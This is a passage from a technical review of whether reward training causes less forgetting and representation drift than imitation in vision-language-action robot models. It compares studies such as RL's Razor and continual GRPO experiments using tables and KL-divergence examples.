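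Nothing in reward training directly preserves these directions, since even PPO's limits constrain only the actions. Testing whether the directions in a trainable backbone move enough to break such tools requires applying the old tool and a retrained one to checkpoints from before and after reward training, using the same labelled inputs. None of the measurements described here makes that comparison on a VLA. Even for imitation, Kachaev and colleagues and Dalal and colleagues fitted a new probe to each model, which tests whether information survives but not whether the old probe would still have found it.

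## Does reward training cause more drift than imitation?

In most direct comparisons, models that learn from their own rewarded attempts keep more of their earlier abilities than models that imitate demonstrations. But these comparisons mostly count completed tasks or correct answers, so they measure forgetting rather than representation drift. The advantage depends on which weights the developer trains. Whether it extends to an insulated backbone depends on why reward training causes less forgetting.

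### Two opposing predictions

Reward training could cause more drift because the reward doesn't depend on abilities the task doesn't use. A robot that folds a shirt earns the same reward even if its backbone can no longer tell a spoon from a fork. The action loss in imitation has the same gap, but insulated recipes address it by also training on web data, which descriptions of reward training often don't mention. Reward training also tends to cover few tasks, sometimes with a single instruction.

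The updates are also noisy, and random steps cancel only partly: after 10,000 of them, all the same size, the weights typically end up about 100 step lengths from where they started. Repeated rounds can add to the distance, because PPO's limits move with the policy. (π\*0.6 restarts from its pre-trained checkpoint partly to avoid such accumulation.)

On-policy reward training may cause less drift than imitation because it learns from actions that the current policy already produces. Suppose a policy always grasps a shirt by the collar and always succeeds, while a human demonstrator grasps the sleeve. Every attempt earns the same reward, so the advantages are zero and the policy gradient doesn't change the policy. Imitation would push the policy towards grasping the sleeve, even though this can't improve its success rate.

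Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Simple Recipe Works* that a success label carries at most one bit per episode, while a demonstration specifies an action at every step. The 50,000 practice episodes in one of their experiments therefore convey at most 50,000 bits about the task, and their adapters have about 100 million trainable parameters to store them in. This doesn't guarantee that the model changes little, since noise can move the weights without the model learning anything.

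### PPO and imitation on the same robot task

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues compared reward training with imitation on OpenVLA, using rank-32 adapters for both. The simulated robot had to put a named object on a yellow plate. Training covered 16 objects, 16 table appearances and varied positions.

The released OpenVLA did poorly on this task, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 140 demonstrations. They then trained it with PPO, using a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. A run took about 42 hours on one A100 graphics card. The imitation baseline learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion planner, a program that computes paths for the arm. Larger sets of up to 64,000 demonstrations did not improve performance.

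The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show each result divided by the same method's score under training conditions.

| Test | Imitation | PPO | Imitation, share kept | PPO, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Vision: unseen table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Vision: strong texture overlay on objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
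| Vision: strong overlay on the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| Semantics: unseen object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| Semantics: reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| Semantics: two unseen objects, one named | 29.7% | 57.8% | 38% | 62% |
| Semantics: two unseen receptacles, one named | 45.8% | 59.9% | 59% | 64% |
| Execution: unseen positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
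| Execution: unseen starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Execution: object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

PPO succeeded more often in every row, but it also started from a higher score under training conditions. The two methods kept about the same share of their starting scores under visual changes, while PPO kept a much larger share under execution changes. The semantic results were mixed, with PPO clearly ahead on unseen objects and slightly ahead on unseen receptacles.

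These semantic gains seem to reflect better task execution more than better-preserved language knowledge in the backbone. The rewording test has only one object and one plate, so the robot doesn't have to choose between objects as it does in two-object scenes. With two unseen objects, the imitation policy grasped correctly in 65.6% of trials and the PPO policy in 75.0%. If this measure counts only grasps of the named object, as the reward does, PPO chose correctly about 9 percentage points more often but completed the task 28 points more often. With two familiar objects, the grasp rates were almost the same (79.7% and 82.3%), but PPO still completed the task 13 points more often.

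Most of the difference therefore arose after the robot had grasped the right object. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that the robot learned through trial and error to grasp in a way that depends less on the type of object. πRL's gains with a frozen backbone showed that handling can improve without better representations of words. Liu and colleagues did not measure representations, so their results don't show whether PPO changed the backbone more or less than imitation did.

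The two methods also learned from different movements. PPO's attempts covered more of the workspace and more gripper orientations than the planner's paths, and included mistakes the robot had to recover from. Human demonstrations with more variety might have narrowed the gap. All of the tests were variations on one pick-and-place task, so they measure how well a new skill generalises, not whether the model kept older skills.

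### Forgetting and distance from the original policy

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied the survival of older skills directly. They trained models on a new task by reinforcement learning or imitation, then tested them on unrelated tasks. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from those of the original model. With $\pi_0$ for the original policy, $\pi$ for the trained one and $x$ for an input from the new task, this distance is

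$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The shirt example shows why reward training could keep $D$ small. Let the original policy grasp the collar 50% of the time, the sleeve 30% and the hem 20%, and let only hem grasps fail. A reward-trained policy can cut hem grasps to 1% and keep the other two in their old proportion, at 61.9% and 37.1%. A policy that imitates a demonstrator who prefers the sleeve might end at 1% collar, 98% sleeve and 1% hem. Both succeed 99% of the time, but their distances from the original policy are very different:

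$$D_{\text{reward}} = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.619} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.371} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.01} \approx 0.43, \qquad D_{\text{imitation}} \approx 2.20 .$$

Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve between $D$ and forgetting, which explained 96% of the variation for a small image classifier and 71% for language models. In the classifier, the size of the change in activations explained only 52% to 55%, and the change in weights 34% to 58%. Drift and forgetting are therefore related, but a method that forgets less does not necessarily drift less.

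They also prove, for a simplified setting, that policy gradients converge to the successful policy closest to the starting point:

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\,\Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $P^*$ contains the policies that always succeed and $\Pi$ those that the model can represent. The proof divides learning into two alternating steps. Keeping only the successful outputs of a policy gives the closest distribution that always succeeds, and the model then fits itself to that distribution.

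The theorem assumes a single decision, a finite set of possible outputs and a reward of 0 or 1, whereas a VLA with an action expert makes hundreds of decisions per episode and outputs continuous movements. The theorem also assumes that the policies form an exponential family containing a perfect policy, and that fitting errors shrink fast enough. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family, and they treat the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

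The theorem also measures distance in the opposite direction from $D$. If the shirt policy stopped using the hem completely, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ would be only 0.22, but $D$ would be infinite because the original policy used it. In the classifier, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, so the difference may matter little in practice.

A further experiment tested the effects of reward and data source separately. On science questions, a language model that sampled its own answers and imitated only the correct ones behaved much like one trained with GRPO. A model that learned from a fixed set of good and bad answers behaved like one trained by ordinary imitation. Learning from the model's own current outputs thus seems to matter more than penalising bad ones. In the classifier experiment, imitation even caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the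 labels were the correct ones closest to the original model's outputs.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained OpenVLA in simulation to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. At the same level of success with the can, models trained with reward kept more of the drawer skill than models trained by imitation. The imitation data came from RT-1, another robot model, which may move in ways that OpenVLA rarely would. Imitating more familiar movements might have disrupted the drawer skill less. The experiment covers one new task and one kind of old skill, and it does not test language.

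In their most relevant measurement, they used random Wikipedia paragraphs to compare each model's representations before and after training, with a variant of CKA that considers only inputs that are close neighbours in both models. Among models with similar success on the new task, similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after imitation. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning causes less drift, but apparently in a text-only language model. It is only suggestive for VLAs, whose training has to connect words with images and movements.

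### Does the argument cover advantage conditioning?

Shenfeld and colleagues say they did not study online methods that reuse data from other policies. RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6, trains on such data, so neither their theorem nor their experiments cover it directly.

Part of the argument still applies. If the label depends only on the action, the policy conditioned on the positive label corresponds exactly to the first step of the proof. Of all distributions that contain only positive actions, it is the closest to the training data, but not to the pre-trained model.

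Suppose half of the data for the shirt task comes from the original policy and half from a person who always grasps the sleeve. The mixture is then 25% collar, 65% sleeve and 10% hem. If the labels reduce the hem to 1% and keep the ratio of collar to sleeve, the policy uses the collar 27.5% of the time and the sleeve 71.5%. Its distance $D$ from the original policy is 0.64, compared with 0.43 for the reward-trained policy above and 2.20 for pure imitation. RECAP comes closer to imitation as the human data differs more from the model's own behaviour and makes up more of the mixture.

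Some indirect evidence also supports training on stored attempts, such as RECAP's autonomous episodes, and distillation into a VLA. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate the outputs of a reward-trained model, and it kept as much earlier ability as the reward-trained model did. In robotics, however, Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a VLA on its own earlier successes gave the worst results on new tasks. They collected those successes only once, though, while an on-policy method collects new ones after each update.

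Even a small $D$ for the robot's movements would be little evidence of how far an insulated backbone has drifted, because the backbone also learns to predict the poor attempts. Amin and colleagues do not report the divergence for the expert or for the tokens.

### Learning one robot task after another

Continual learning is a harder test, because the model can forget earlier tasks each time it learns a new one. Hu and colleagues trained VLAs with GRPO on a sequence of simulated tasks, with no access to earlier tasks and no special protection against forgetting. Their main experiments used OpenVLA-OFT with rank-32 adapters on three LIBERO suites. They measured forgetting as the drop in success on tasks the model had already learned, so a negative value means improvement.

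| Training | Final success on trained tasks (change from start) | Forgetting | Change on tasks never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, LIBERO spatial tasks | 81.2% (+24.3) | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| Reward, LIBERO object tasks | 93.2% (+37.6) | 1.0 | +5.8 |
| Reward, LIBERO long tasks | 89.8% (+6.8) | −2.4 | +3.3 |
| Reward, OpenVLA on ManiSkill | 70.9% (+19.4) | −1.0 | +11.0 |
| Reward, π0 on RoboCasa | 29.5% (+10.6) | −0.1 | +2.7 |
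| Imitation, LIBERO spatial tasks | 29.9% (−27.0) | 78.7 | −50.4 |
| Reward without adapters, LIBERO spatial tasks | 7.3% (−49.6) | 40.9 | −51.5 |

The order of tasks made little difference. In three other orders of the spatial tasks, forgetting was 1.4, 1.6 and −0.3 points. The model also retained earlier tasks well in a sequence of 30 tasks. Techniques meant to prevent forgetting often slowed learning. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached only 66.1% on the spatial suite.

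Imitation started from the same success rate, about 57%, and left the model almost unable to do tasks outside the sequence. This is the strongest evidence in a VLA that reward training causes less forgetting than imitation. Hu and colleagues explain the result with the divergence argument, although they write the divergence in the direction that Shenfeld and colleagues found slightly less predictive of forgetting.

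When Hu and colleagues removed the adapters, on-policy reward training did not protect the model from forgetting. They point out that this conflicts with studies of language models, where on-policy training seemed to be enough. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, found full-rank weight changes under every training method, yet their reward-trained models forgot little.

A small adapter rank doesn't explain the difference. With adapters of rank 512, the changes spread over about as many directions per layer as in full training (303 against 324 on average), but forgetting was only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to a subset of layers that changed in unusually many directions under full training. The overall size of the change may also explain it, since by their measure it was about ten times as large under full training as with the rank-512 adapters. A lower learning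 rate might have kept the change under full training smaller. The full-training run ended at 7.3% success, so it may also have collapsed for reasons unrelated to forgetting, much as VLA-RL did when its learning rate was too high.

They also examined whether a large pretrained model protects itself by leaving new tasks room to learn without disturbing old ones. For each weight $d$, let $g_d$ be the gradient from the new task and $f_d$ the sensitivity of the pre-training tasks to that weight, scaled so that the largest value is 1. Their measure of interference,

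$$E_F = \frac{\sum_d f_d\, g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2},$$

is near 0 if the new task pushes mainly on weights that the old tasks hardly depend on. It was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for a policy with 12 million parameters, which did lose its earlier abilities. Size alone is probably not the reason, at least among large models. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off under imitation in language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

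Hu and colleagues say that VLAs with diffusion-type action heads, which they say include the flow-based π0, often needed tighter limits, such as a lower adapter rank. They suspect that these policies drift more easily. Every measure in the table counts completed robot tasks, so the table doesn't show whether the models could still answer questions about a picture.

Other papers on continual learning disagree about how fragile VLAs are. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) makes the claim in its title. If it holds for imitation, the severe forgetting in Hu and colleagues' imitation run may reflect their particular setup. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) argues that a key cause of lost performance is deterioration in the structure linking representations of different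 modalities. Hu and colleagues measured success and weight change, which could miss this damage.

### Reward training that does forget

Reward training does not by itself prevent drift in vision-language models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five subjects in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and then tested it on 11 general benchmarks not used in training.

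| Training | Average on each subject just after learning it | Average on all five at the end | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5% |
| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO, the method they propose | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Reward training again caused less forgetting than imitation, but still a good deal. On RealWorldQA, however, which asks about real-world scenes and so is close to what a robot needs, GRPO lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 47.6%, while imitation lowered it to 51.2%. These models output text, not movements, so the size of the loss may not carry over to robots.

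Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence has to be measured on the old tasks. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task satisfies

$$|\text{loss}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\text{old}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar{D}_{\text{old}}$ the average divergence per token on the old task. For answers of up to eight tokens scored 0 or 1, a divergence of 0.01 per token allows accuracy to fall by up to 20 percentage points. The bound is loose, but it concerns the right inputs. Small changes in how a robot folds shirts do not limit how much its answers about photographs may change.

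This is consistent with the correlation that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Divergence on the new task can predict forgetting across many training runs without causing or bounding it, and the prediction may fail when the old and new tasks have little in common, as in the extreme case of answering questions and folding shirts. The argument also supports co-training on web data, which trains the backbone on inputs like those of the old tasks, where forgetting would occur.

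CPO works without old data. It finds the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. Penalising changes to a random set of weights of the same size hardly helped, with a final average of 56.2% against CPO's 67.3%. So it seems to matter which weights change, as well as how far the outputs move.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports applying πRL's PPO stage to π0.5 after imitation on LIBERO. The standard model's scores on two kinds of altered test, "Swap" and "Task", changed by at most four points. After reward training, its best score in each suite was between 93% and 98% and its worst was between 16% and 20%. Reward training therefore neither caused nor fixed the model's main weaknesses. If the runs froze the backbone, which is πRL's default, they could not have shown any drift there.

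The same experiment contains a small sign that reward training undid some earlier progress. The paper's own remedy had improved two versions of π0.5 on the altered tests. Reward training then lowered both versions' "Swap" scores on the long tasks, although they kept most of their advantage.

### What else differed besides the reward

The reassuring VLA results from Liu and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues may not apply to π\*0.6 because they come from models trained with adapters. Amin and colleagues describe training all of π\*0.6 end to end, which resembles the setting in which Hu and colleagues saw severe forgetting. RECAP's supervised loss may be more stable than GRPO, but it lacks the on-policy data that is supposed to protect the model.

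| Comparison | Weights trained | Source of the imitation data | Test of what survived | Measurement of the backbone's representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* | Rank-32 adapters | Motion planner | Variations on the trained task | None |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, robot test | Not stated | Another robot model, RT-1 | Opening and closing drawers | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Rank-32 adapters; all weights in one ablation | Demonstrations | Earlier tasks and tasks never trained | None; weight changes only |
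| Luo and colleagues (no robot) | All weights for imitation | Labelled answers | Earlier subjects and general benchmarks | None |

The amount of training is harder to equalise. Shenfeld and colleagues compare models at equal success on the new task, which is useful to a developer who needs a certain success rate. Their comparison does not show whether one reward update changes a model less than one imitation update, because the two methods may need very different numbers of updates. Robot developers also tend to use reward training to improve on the success rate that imitation achieved. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, PPO reached 94% under training conditions and imitation reached 78%, and the extra success could have come with more drift.

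All the VLA comparisons took place in simulation, where a developer can collect tens of thousands of attempts and discard them after one update. With only a few hundred autonomous episodes per iteration, as in the π\*0.6 experiments, a developer has to reuse old attempts, which weakens the case that reward training causes less drift than imitation. However, training on real robots may involve fewer updates, which would reduce drift.

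The starting checkpoint can also hide damage, since Kachaev and colleagues found that OpenVLA had already lost much of its ability to recognise symbols. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Jin and colleagues (2025) in which reward training recovered abilities that imitation had degraded. A robot model could improve in this way and still end up further from the original vision-language model than it was before imitation. Comparing it only with the checkpoint at the start of reward training would miss that.

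None of these studies trains the same insulated checkpoint once with reward and once by imitation, then measures how much the backbone changed in each case. Hu and colleagues started both methods at the same level of success, but used a model without knowledge insulation and measured no representations. Shenfeld and colleagues did measure representations, but on Wikipedia text.
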